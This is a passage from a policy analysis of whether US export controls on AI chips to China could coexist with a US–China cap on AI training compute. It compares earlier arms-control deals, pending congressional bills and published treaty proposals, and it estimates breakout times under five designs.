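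The Soviet Union also had less to fear from a sudden American breakout. Hundreds of additional American missiles would have taken years to build, satellites would probably have seen their silos, and the Soviet Union would still have had enough warheads to retaliate. The negotiators paid special attention to large radars, the slowest part of a missile defence to build, and restricted them partly because a country that already had them could add interceptors quickly. In AI the slow parts are chips, buildings and power supplies, which companies on both sides already own for commercial reasons. A cap that leaves these in place would also leave the kind of breakout capacity that the missile agreements were designed to avoid.

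Judging by these earlier agreements, an embargo need not prevent an agreement if the weaker country can reach the limit and can respond to a violation with its own resources. China could meet the first condition under a cap on training runs, but it is much less likely to meet the second while it has only about a seventh of America's compute.

### Iran's limits and partial sanctions relief

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China came closer to regulating the same item as the embargo. For ten to fifteen years, Iran would operate no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep at most 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. International inspectors would follow uranium from the mine onwards and monitor the factories that made centrifuge parts. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia and filled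 the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete.

The purpose was to lengthen Iran's breakout time, and a simplified calculation shows how the limits did so:

breakout time = enrichment work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Suppose that a bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% and that one of Iran's basic centrifuges does 0.9 units of work a year. Producing that uranium takes about 4,800 units starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,360 starting from uranium enriched to 3.5%, because most of the work is already done.

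| Situation | Centrifuges running | Starting material | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | About 9,000 | Uranium at 3.5% | 2 months |
| Fewer centrifuges only | 5,060 | Uranium at 3.5% | 3.6 months |
| Stockpile removed only | About 9,000 | Natural uranium | 7 months |
| Both limits | 5,060 | Natural uranium | 13 months |

The last figure leaves out the 300 kilograms that Iran could keep, which would shorten the time, and the weeks needed to rearrange the machines, which would lengthen it. It is still close to the official estimate of about a year. Removing the stockpile lengthened the time more than removing centrifuges did, and doing both lengthened it by more than the sum of the separate effects. Chips that China already owns are like both the stockpile and the centrifuges in this respect, so a cap that counted only new sales would leave most of the breakout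 capacity in place.

In return, the United Nations and the European Union ended most of their economic sanctions over the nuclear programme. The United States stopped penalising foreign companies for buying Iranian oil and for much other trade with Iran. Iran roughly doubled its crude oil exports and regained access to money frozen abroad. But the United States kept its own ban on most trade with Iran, as well as its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles. UN restrictions on arms sales were to last five more years, and restrictions on missile technology were to last eight.

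After the 2015 nuclear deal, the sanctions that remained on Iran reduced the benefit of lifting the others. Many large European banks still refused Iranian business because a transaction that indirectly involved a sanctioned organisation, such as the Revolutionary Guards, could bring heavy American fines. Iranian officials complained that they had met their obligations without getting the expected benefits. Partly lifting chip controls could have the same result. If Washington allowed exports of advanced chips but kept leading Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, companies might avoid even legal sales. Beijing would probably want a list of permitted buyers.

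Iran could still buy nuclear equipment under the deal, but only through a licensed channel. A supplier's government submitted each proposed sale to a working group of the deal's members, which made a recommendation to the UN Security Council. The channel was to operate for ten years, and the supplier's government had to be able to check how Iran used the goods. Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in its early years, so it never handled anything near the volume of the chip trade. Neither the naval treaty nor the missile agreements had a similar system for licensing purchases of the items they restricted.

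### How the snapback clause worked

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal thought Iran might cheat and Russia or China might then veto new UN sanctions. They therefore agreed that any member of the deal could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and that the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so no country could block the return of sanctions. The clause was to expire in October 2025.

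The United States committed the first serious breach. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored all the American sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The snapback clause gave Iran no comparable remedy. Iran could only reduce its own compliance, and it had stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds for doing so. It waited a year before exceeding the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and in July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

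The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A resolution to keep sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return failed a week later. UN sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, seven years after the American withdrawal. Iran, Russia and China called the step legally invalid.

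The clause worked as written, because no veto stopped the sanctions from returning. But Russia and China could still refuse to enforce them, and by then the deal that the sanctions were meant to protect had largely ceased to exist. Chinese officials have first-hand experience of the clause from both the negotiations and the dispute over the return of sanctions.

A chip deal would differ from the Iran nuclear deal in what each side could recover if it failed. Washington could restore its sanctions on Iran in months, and Iran could rebuild its enrichment with its own machines in a few years. A snapback on chip sales would not recover the chips already delivered, and if Washington broke the cap, no clause could restore the secrecy of China's data centres. The Iran deal still shows that a remedy against cheating has to cover both countries and the case in which one leaves.

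### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the longest-lasting bargain of this kind. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and accepted inspections, and in return Article IV promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Article III forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to these countries without international safeguards, and Belfield models his proposed chip rules on this. After India used imported technology for a nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries added stricter rules through the separate Nuclear Suppliers Group. Many developing countries complained that the suppliers were taking back part of what the treaty had promised, and Belfield notes that critics see an unfair divide between those who may have the dangerous technology and those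 who may not. The treaty has lasted more than half a century despite this complaint, partly because most members did not want nuclear weapons enough to leave. China joined the treaty in 1992 and the suppliers' group in 2004 as one of the five countries the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, whereas under a chip agreement modelled on the NPT it would be among the countries asking for supplies.

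### Which cap the earlier cases resemble

These agreements differ most in whether the embargo covered the thing they limited. In each case, the weaker country could reach its limit with its own industry, which might not be true under a compute cap.

| Agreement | What it limited | Did an embargo cover the same thing? | Could the weaker side reach its limit without imports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and aircraft carriers | No | Yes |
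| Strategic arms agreements | Missile launchers, later also bombers | No, though CoCom restricted some tools for making them | Yes |
| Iran nuclear deal | Uranium enrichment | Yes, except through a licensed channel | Yes |
| Cap on training runs, with the controls kept | FLOP used for one model | Partly, since controls restrict chips | Yes, at 10^27 FLOP |
| Equal cap on total chips, with the controls kept | AI chips | Yes | Not for many years |

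Among these cases, a cap on training runs therefore has reasonable precedents, but an equal cap on chips with every export control in place has none. Negotiators could instead give China a lower limit, close to the stock it already has, as Hughes did with Japan. China could reach that limit without American chips, but both governments would have signed an agreement allowing the United States about seven times as much compute. Japan's admirals campaigned for more than a decade against a ratio that gave their country three-fifths of the American limit.

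## Whether Washington could promise to lift the controls and keep the promise

Instead of giving China a lower limit, the United States could lift enough of the controls for China to reach an equal one. Under current law, the president could lift nearly all of them without a vote in Congress. The next president could restore them just as easily, so Beijing would have to judge how long a promise to lift them would last.

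### Who can change the controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president authority over exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and BIS exercises most of it. The act does not list particular chips or machines. BIS decides which exports need a licence and how it will judge applications, and can change both by publishing a rule. Section 1762 exempts these rules from the usual requirements to seek public comment and delay the start date, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

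BIS can also act without issuing a rule. It can notify a company in writing that a product now needs a licence, or grant licences more freely. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments review applications, and the president settles disagreements they cannot resolve. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the present controls as open to change "at the whim of an administration".

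Congress can take back part of this discretion by passing a law, and in December 2026 it is close to doing so.

### Three bills in the defence act

House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bills will probably become law.

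The White House could still object. In August it opposed the bills, according to Semafor. By November it was advising on their wording and had added its own provisions, though it had endorsed none of the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia got a similar measure removed from the defence bill with White House support. A veto would be less likely to work, since Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the defence act in January 2021.

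| Bill | Main provisions | What a president could still offer China alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and requires certifications to Congress before sales of weaker ones | H200-class chips, after certification |
| MATCH Act | Writes existing equipment controls into law and presses allies to match them | Licences to service some machines |
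| Chip Security Act | Requires exported AI chips to have a tracking or inventory mechanism | Any chip that is otherwise legal, with that mechanism |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would restrict a bargain over chips most directly. It would cancel all existing licences to sell covered chips to China and require BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. BIS would also have to refuse every licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the line that now separates the H200 from Blackwell, and could not raise that line until two years after the strategy.

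The Senate's defence bill shortened the ban to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reprinted by the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks. If the bill becomes law this month, the ban will run until about June 2028. Trump has talked of selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, so the ban would barely affect that plan, but it would stop him from offering those chips in exchange for a cap before then.

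The April text also requires BIS to certify, 30 days before it approves a sale of weaker chips, that the sale would not harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power. A sale meant to help China reach an equal limit would seem to fail that test. The sponsor's summary of the July version, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), lists certifications on American supply, foundry capacity, end users and remote access, but not this one. If the final text included this requirement, it would be a serious obstacle to any deal on total chips.

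A separate House version would let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within 30 days, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January despite White House pressure, according to MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips*. But a president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to stop the sale. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales and has never stopped one that way. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

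The MATCH Act would do for chipmaking equipment what the OVERWATCH Act does for chips, but without a time limit. ChinaTalk reports that the bill would require the executive branch to keep the existing controls on equipment and on firms such as SMIC, and that no later administration could remove them on its own. The original bill would have barred foreign toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but under a softer version agreed by negotiators they would need American permission.

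The Chip Security Act would leave the president free to sell chips to China but could make China less willing to buy them. The text that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose location software or periodic audits, among other methods. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that owners could hide chips before an expected audit. Beijing already suspects American chips of containing backdoors and might refuse ones that report their location to Washington.

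China's government attacked all three bills in July, when they entered the Senate's defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills would make Washington's most valuable concessions under a cap depend on another vote in Congress, even if nobody there had a cap in mind.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

An American promise on equipment would also depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments. The Dutch government licensed the sale of one EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML never shipped the machine. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, the best alternative to EUV, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both governments acted under American pressure but used their own laws,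 and each can tighten or relax its rules without asking Washington.

Washington can often block sales of Dutch or Japanese chipmaking machines. Many contain American parts, such as the light source in ASML's EUV machines, and BIS claims authority over some foreign tools because of those parts. In December 2024 it exempted both countries from its newest claim because their own rules were similar. The proposed MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions before Washington applied its own rules to their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets.

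Washington cannot use any of these powers to make an ally sell chipmaking tools to China. If it lifted its own equipment controls, Chinese factories could buy from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the main American toolmakers, but they would still need a Dutch licence for EUV machines. Suppose the American, Dutch and Japanese governments each had an independent 80% chance of keeping their promises for ten years. A modern factory that needed tools from all three countries would then have about a 51% chance of being able to keep buying them throughout that period (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

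The Dutch would probably agree to sell at least the older machines. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, and the Dutch foreign minister opposes the American bill. Japan is harder to predict because its relations with China have been poor since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke in November 2025 about a possible war over Taiwan.

An American promise to allow servicing would mainly help Chinese factories that use American etching, deposition and inspection tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron are already allowed to maintain machines in Chinese factories, as ChinaTalk notes, while their American competitors are not.

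### The record of reversals

Washington has changed its technology controls on China often since January 2025, usually by rule or letter and always without a vote in Congress.

| Measure | Introduced | What happened next | Time until the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | The administration dropped it before it took effect | Four months |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Nvidia got permission to resume sales | Three months |
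| Licence requirement for chip-design software | May 2025 | BIS withdrew it | About six weeks |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | BIS suspended it for a year, then for two more months | Six weeks |

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its H20 chip would last indefinitely, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and orders. Three months later Nvidia could sell the chip again, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chip posed. Chinese officials could conclude that the stated reasons for a control do not predict how long it will last.

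Every change in the table loosened a restriction, which may reassure Beijing, but Washington can use the same powers to tighten controls. It did so in November 2026, when it restricted rented chips, a step that no published term of the truce forbade.

Washington's handling of the Affiliates Rule is the best evidence that it keeps its word. BIS suspended the rule in exchange for a Chinese suspension, kept it suspended for the full year, and extended the suspension when China extended its own. The US promise had an end date and was matched by a Chinese one, and the president who made it was still in office. But National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* says that whether the rule returns on 10 January may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

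A longer promise would have to survive a change of president, and the record there is worse. Trump left the Iran deal while Iran was complying, and he dropped the Diffusion Rule within months of taking over from Biden. He kept Biden's core controls on Blackwell-class chips, memory and equipment. In these cases, restrictions on rivals outlasted concessions to them.

A president cannot bind Congress either. If Trump had promised in Busan to add no new controls, Congress could still have passed the three bills, and he could have truthfully said that he had kept his promise.

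### What a promise that can be cancelled is worth

The earlier bargaining example can show how much this doubt reduces the deal's value to China. In it, a cap with all the controls in place leaves China at −1, and lifting the chip controls adds 3, for a total of +2. Suppose the 3 is spread evenly over a ten-year agreement signed in July 2027, and China stays under the cap throughout. Suppose also that Washington has the same chance of cancelling its part at the start of each new presidential term, in January 2029, 2033 and 2037.

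| Chance of cancellation at each new term | Expected years of access | Value of access to China | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 2.1 | +1.1 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| 75% | 2.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

China refuses to sign if the chance of cancellation is above about two-thirds. If the chance is lower, China still signs, but it gains less and has a reason to demand something extra, such as the lifting of some equipment controls.

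Signing can leave China worse off in this calculation because China is assumed to stay in the cap after Washington cancels. If it could leave on the day Washington cancelled, it would gain 0.2 for each year the deal lasted, so signing would be worthwhile however soon the deal ended. In practice, China could not fully recover the secrecy of its data centres or the projects it had stopped. Doubt about American promises therefore matters most if China has to give these up early.

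Beijing's confidence in an American concession also depends on when China would receive the benefits and whether Washington could withdraw them. China would keep any chips that arrived before a cancellation. Machines ordered in 2027 for a new factory would probably produce few chips before 2031 or 2032, when another president would be in office and could stop the deliveries and the servicing. Washington could cut off rented compute within weeks. Finished chips are therefore the concession Beijing can rely on most, and the one Washington should be slowest to make, because it could not take them back.

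### China's promises face the same doubt

Chinese leaders can change course even more easily than American ones, because no independent court or opposition party can hold them to an agreement. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, China promised to buy a set amount of American goods over two years, but it bought less than 60% of that amount. The United States has also complained repeatedly about deliveries under the promises China has made on rare earths since 2025.

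Xi Jinping has no term limit, so an election every four years does not put China's promises at risk. They are steadier than American promises only as long as he wants to keep them. Beijing also distinguishes between ending a measure and suspending it. In November 2025 it ended its restrictions on 15 American organisations but only suspended those on 16 others, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026).

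Under a cap, China's main concession would be to admit inspectors, and it could expel them in a day. This would alert Washington, but an open breakout could take as little as 22 days. Each government would be asking the other to give up something lasting in return for a promise that could end at short notice.

### Executive agreement, treaty or statute

A president could make the American promise in several legal forms.

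| Form | Votes needed | Likely speed | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule or licence | None | Days or weeks | Any president, at once |
| Executive agreement | None | Weeks or months | Any president, usually after giving notice |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Many months or years | In practice any president, after giving notice |
| Statute | A majority of the House, in practice 60 senators, and the president's signature | Months or years | Congress, though a president may decline to enforce it |

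The president can make an executive agreement with another country without the Senate's consent. Such an agreement can commit the United States to use powers the president already has, such as granting licences, but it cannot override a ban that Congress has passed. A 1961 law bars the executive from committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with legislation. Nobody has tested whether AI chips count as armaments. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by joint resolution, and it could approve a compute cap the same way.

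A treaty is the most formal kind of promise and the hardest to obtain, since 34 senators can block it. New START, the last major nuclear treaty with Russia, took more than eight months in 2010 to get from signature to a Senate vote. A treaty is also less durable than it looks, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush left the treaty on missile defences this way in 2002, and Trump left the one on medium-range missiles in 2019. A treaty would be useful to Beijing mainly as evidence that both American parties supported the bargain.

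A statute is the most durable way to lift the controls, because a later president needs a new law to repeal it. But a president could still declare a national emergency and restrict exports under a separate law, as presidents did to run the whole export-control system from 2001 to 2018, after the previous statute had lapsed. A president can also decline to enforce a statute. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and Trump postponed enforcement for about a year while he negotiated a sale. A law lifting the controls would be safer for Beijing if it also barred the president from restoring them under emergency powers, though Congress would be very reluctant to accept that limit.

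### What each form could carry

A president could realistically offer, by rule or executive agreement, to keep the Affiliates Rule suspended, license H200-class chips on easier terms and let American firms service older machines. These concessions are modest, but he could make them quickly and China could easily verify them. He could also promise to propose no new controls, but Congress could still add its own.

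The legislation's effect on memory and rented chips is less certain and depends on the final wording. BIS lists high-bandwidth memory under the same entry as AI chips, 3A090, and the Senate's April text covers data-centre products in that entry. Selling Huawei a yearly quota of memory might therefore require the same certifications to Congress as selling H200s. The OVERWATCH Act also contains provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in overseas data centres, so the president might lose the power to relax November's rule by himself.

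If the defence act passes, lifting the controls on Blackwell chips before mid-2028, or on the equipment listed in the MATCH Act, will require a new statute. Congress seems unlikely to pass one, because the restrictions have support in both parties. The Senate's OVERWATCH bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republicans and 9 Democrats backing the House version of the MATCH Act. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, also supports the restrictions.

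A treaty could set the cap, define the rights of inspectors and ban the use of their findings to enforce export controls. It is the least likely instrument to include chip sales, because adding them would give senators who might accept limits on AI a reason to vote against the whole agreement. The most likely combination is a treaty or joint resolution for the cap and executive promises for the chips. China's obligations would then be set out in an agreement approved by Congress, while the chip sales it received in return would depend on one president's promise.

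## Proposals that keep, convert or phase out the controls under a cap

Beijing would depend less on one president's promise if the agreement itself set the rules for trade in chips. The most detailed published draft of such an agreement does this by replacing most American controls on China with a system that the two governments would run together.

### Turning the controls on outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. It would ban training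 runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors to approve any other run above 10^22. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site open to inspectors. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern by consensus, so each would have a veto.

Under Article VI, a technical body of the Council would track sales of AI chips between members and would normally approve them. Sales of the equipment that makes AI chips would need the consent of the whole Council, which would weigh the risk of the buyer diverting the machines or leaving the agreement. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to non-members. China, now the main target of chip export controls, would therefore become one of the two governments in charge of them. It could buy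 Nvidia's best chips, but it would have to stop Huawei from selling AI chips to non-members.

The draft treats equipment more strictly because an AI chip lasts only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. MIRI worries most about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Washington could use its veto to keep blocking sales of EUV machines to SMIC. But the rule covers sales within member countries as well as between them, so Beijing could also veto new machines for Intel's factories in Arizona. China could then trade its approval for machines of its own, and Congress would probably find that intolerable.

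High-bandwidth memory fits neither category, because it is neither a processor for AI nor a machine for making one, though inspectors would monitor the factories that make it. On a literal reading, it belongs with other advanced chips, which members could sell to each other freely. SK Hynix could then supply Huawei without limit, which is more than Beijing is known to have asked for in 2025. This may be an oversight, since MIRI leaves the exact definitions to annexes. Lithography machines are also hard to classify, because the same machine can print AI chips and phone chips, and members could trade equipment for making phone chips without restriction.

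Other articles would offset much of what China would gain from Article VI. The draft restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster designs, so SMIC and Huawei would have to stop trying to catch up. Nvidia and TSMC would face the same restrictions but would keep their lead. The Council could also limit the world's yearly output of AI chips to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. Beijing has kept out American chips partly to protect Huawei, and it might not see the right to buy them as enough to make up for freezing its own industry.

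A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its monitored chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This goes much further than a snapback clause, which only stops future sales, but it is also much harder to enforce. The draft allows members to respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes, but few people in Beijing or Washington would believe a threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. MIRI mentions stronger options, including switches that would let each government permanently shut off the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licence.

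A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval would require consensus, so while the Council had only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be a warning sign, but the other government would have to decide on suspicion alone whether to restart its own programme.

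MIRI describes six stages by which governments might reach the agreement and then use the time it provides. The first is a joint declaration, and later ones include yearly confidential disclosures about powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs. MIRI does not mention the American controls on China in any of the stages, and one step it recommends for today is keeping advanced chip production in a small group of countries. China would therefore disclose the location and capacity of its data centres before the United States relaxed any controls, and the chip trade would open all at once when the agreement took effect.

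### Access in return for assurances

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would keep the existing controls but exempt countries that met an international agency's safeguards. Belfield responds to the objection that this would antagonise China by noting that the 2024 controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. He still thinks the agency is more likely to start with American allies and without China, because of US–China rivalry, fears of Chinese espionage and China's objections to the controls.

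The offer is worth less than when he wrote, because H200 licences now let Beijing regain some access to US chips without accepting inspections.

Belfield argues that countries would keep complying because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations appear so quickly that a company has to keep buying to stay competitive. This is a good argument about a race, but under a cap, the compute needed to train a forbidden model stays the same or falls as methods improve. Chips too old to compete at the frontier could still train one. A stockpile is therefore more dangerous under a cap than in a race, and the threat to stop selling new chips is weaker.

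His first practical steps are a registry that gives every advanced chip its own number, followed by records of each change of owner and random audits. These steps would suit almost any agreement that allows chip sales.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the controls might make an international agreement unnecessary. If strong export controls and very good security around AI models preserved the American lead, the United States could regulate its own companies without fear that others would overtake them, at least for a while. Officials who believe this will see the controls as an alternative to a cap and will want major concessions in return for giving them up.

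### Letting China catch up

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not claim that it will happen. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the plan for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describe a verified deal followed by a cautious decade of research into making AI safe, during which the technology's power spreads widely. Buteau's blog summary, *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, lists chip tracking, monitoring of data centres and audit rights among the plan's tools, and adds that many countries and companies would catch up to near the frontier.

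Plan A seems to imply that Washington would relax the chip controls after signing, because China, with a seventh of America's compute, could hardly catch up if it were not allowed to buy more. To protect against a breakout, both governments would destroy any compute added after the deal, including chips China had imported, if the deal collapsed. Suppose China's stock had grown from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to five million and America's from 10.7 million to 13 million. Destroying the additions would restore the original ratio of about seven to one. Like the export controls, this clause would limit China's compute in a breakout, but it would let China use more chips while the deal lasted.

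After ten years the clause would have a different effect, because few of the original chips would still work. Both countries would be left with almost no working chips and would need years to rebuild, which would lengthen both breakout times, though the country with the better factories would rebuild faster.

However, a government that had decided to cheat would not destroy its chips. With five million H100-equivalents, an open training run of 10^27 FLOP would take less than a week. Each side would therefore need a way to disable the other's installed chips on the day the deal failed. This need is greater if the deal is likely to fail, and one commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reads the plan as based on the expectation that the treaty will eventually fall apart. Another commenter, who had worked on the project for months, would prefer a version that heavily restricts the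 supply of compute and tolerates slower progress in methods. Existing controls would fit that version more easily, provided that similar limits applied to American companies.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A has an alarmed president quickly compelling AI companies and binding the country for a decade. But companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress makes the laws and courts decide property claims. The destruction clause could lead to such claims, and Washington might have to compensate the chips' owners. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, ten million H100s would cost more than $300 billion.

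### Five designs and three tests

Negotiators could handle the controls in five broad ways. They could keep them all, lift them all at signing, allow chip sales only to inspected data centres, lift the chip controls but keep those on equipment, or phase the controls out as inspectors verified China's compliance. Some of these can be combined. The MIRI draft, for example, opens the chip trade, requires the chips to go to inspected sites and keeps an American veto over equipment.

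A workable design has to leave the United States enough time to respond to a secret Chinese breakout. The comparison below uses the earlier example, in which China has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, hides 5% of them and needs 10^27 FLOP. It assumes that inspectors take 180 days on average to find a secret run and that Washington needs another 60 days to respond, so a run should take longer than 240 days. This is a modest standard because 180 days is an average, and inspectors would have only about a 63% chance of finding a 240-day run early enough for Washington to respond before it ends.

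The design must also offer China enough to make it sign. In the bargaining example, China's payoff is −1 under a cap with all the controls in place, and free access to chips adds 3. Finally, Washington must be able to deliver what it offers. The table assumes that Congress passes the pending defence act with its three export-control bills.

| Design | Does a secret Chinese run take longer than 240 days? | Does China gain enough to sign? | Can Washington deliver? |
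|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every control | Yes, 441 days, if China declares its smuggled chips | Perhaps, under a cap on training runs; unlikely under an equal cap on chips | Yes, since it need not change anything |
| Lift everything at signing | No, about 180 days after one round of buying and less later | Yes, it could reach an equal limit and build up its own industry | No, Congress and the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to act |
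| Sell chips only into inspected data centres | Yes, about 340 days if 1% of the new chips disappear | Probably, if it trusts the chips | H200s yes, after certification; Blackwell chips only from about mid-2028 |
| Lift chip controls, keep equipment controls | Only with a limit on sales | Probably, though it seems to want memory and equipment more | As for inspected data centres |
| Phase out against verified steps | Yes, if each sale waits until inspections are good enough | Doubtful, because the benefits come late | The early steps yes; the later ones depend on Congress and the next president |

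None of the five designs lengthens the time the United States would need to break out of the cap, so China would still need either much faster inspections in the United States or a cut in American chips.

More chips would help China respond if the United States cheated, but only to a limited extent. In Gan's model, a country restarts its own programme only if it expects a race to give it more than a third of strategic control. If control were proportional to chips, China would need about 5.35 million H100-equivalents, half the American stock, to reach a third. A single round of buying would bring it to 3.7 million, enough for about a quarter.

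### Keeping every control

Keeping the controls under a cap is the easiest design for Washington because it preserves the American lead and requires no vote. Its supporters also think the controls are working. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones only through talent, loopholes and large-scale copying from American models. If that is right, a cap with the controls in place would leave China with few ways to break out quickly.

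The strongest objection to keeping the controls is that they give China a reason to hide its smuggled chips, because declaring them would expose the buyers and their suppliers. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If China hid only a fifth of them, or 132,000, the secret run would take about 250 days instead of 441, which barely passes the test. Keeping the controls could therefore remove much of the time they are supposed to add.

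A ban on using inspection data against buyers would reduce this problem without lifting any control, but only if Chinese companies trusted it. It would also be unpopular with American prosecutors who had spent years on smuggling cases.

### Lifting everything at signing

None of the proposals above would do this. The closest argument for it is a general one for loosening the controls, such as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. The article defends President Trump's decision to license H200 sales, which Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, had called "nuts". It argues that AI progress has levelled off and that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is close, because otherwise they mainly cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market.

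This argument is hard to reconcile with a cap, because governments confident that superintelligence was far away would have little reason to limit AI at all. The claim that progress has levelled off also looks much weaker after 2026. A supporter of lifting all the controls under a cap would have to argue instead that inspections can replace them from the first day.

Inspections probably cannot do that. They would be weakest just after signing, when inspectors had not yet found all of China's existing chips and Chinese companies would be most eager to buy. If China eventually matched America's present 10.7 million H100-equivalents and still hid 5% of them, the secret training run on those chips would take 62 days, too short a time for Washington to stop it by withholding repairs or deliveries.

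Once China also had modern chip factories, negotiators would have to rely entirely on output limits, such as those in the MIRI draft, and on inspectors in every large chip factory.

### Selling chips only into inspected data centres

Under this proposal, China could buy advanced American chips, but only for sites where inspectors could count them and check their use. Suppose Chinese companies bought 2.2 million H100-equivalents, the earlier estimate for one round of buying, and 1% of them disappeared. China would then have 97,000 hidden chips, including 75,000 from its old stock, and the secret run would take about 340 days. If a little under 3% disappeared, the run would take less than 240 days. Inspectors could probably keep losses below that level, because they would know how many chips had arrived and could recount them every few weeks.

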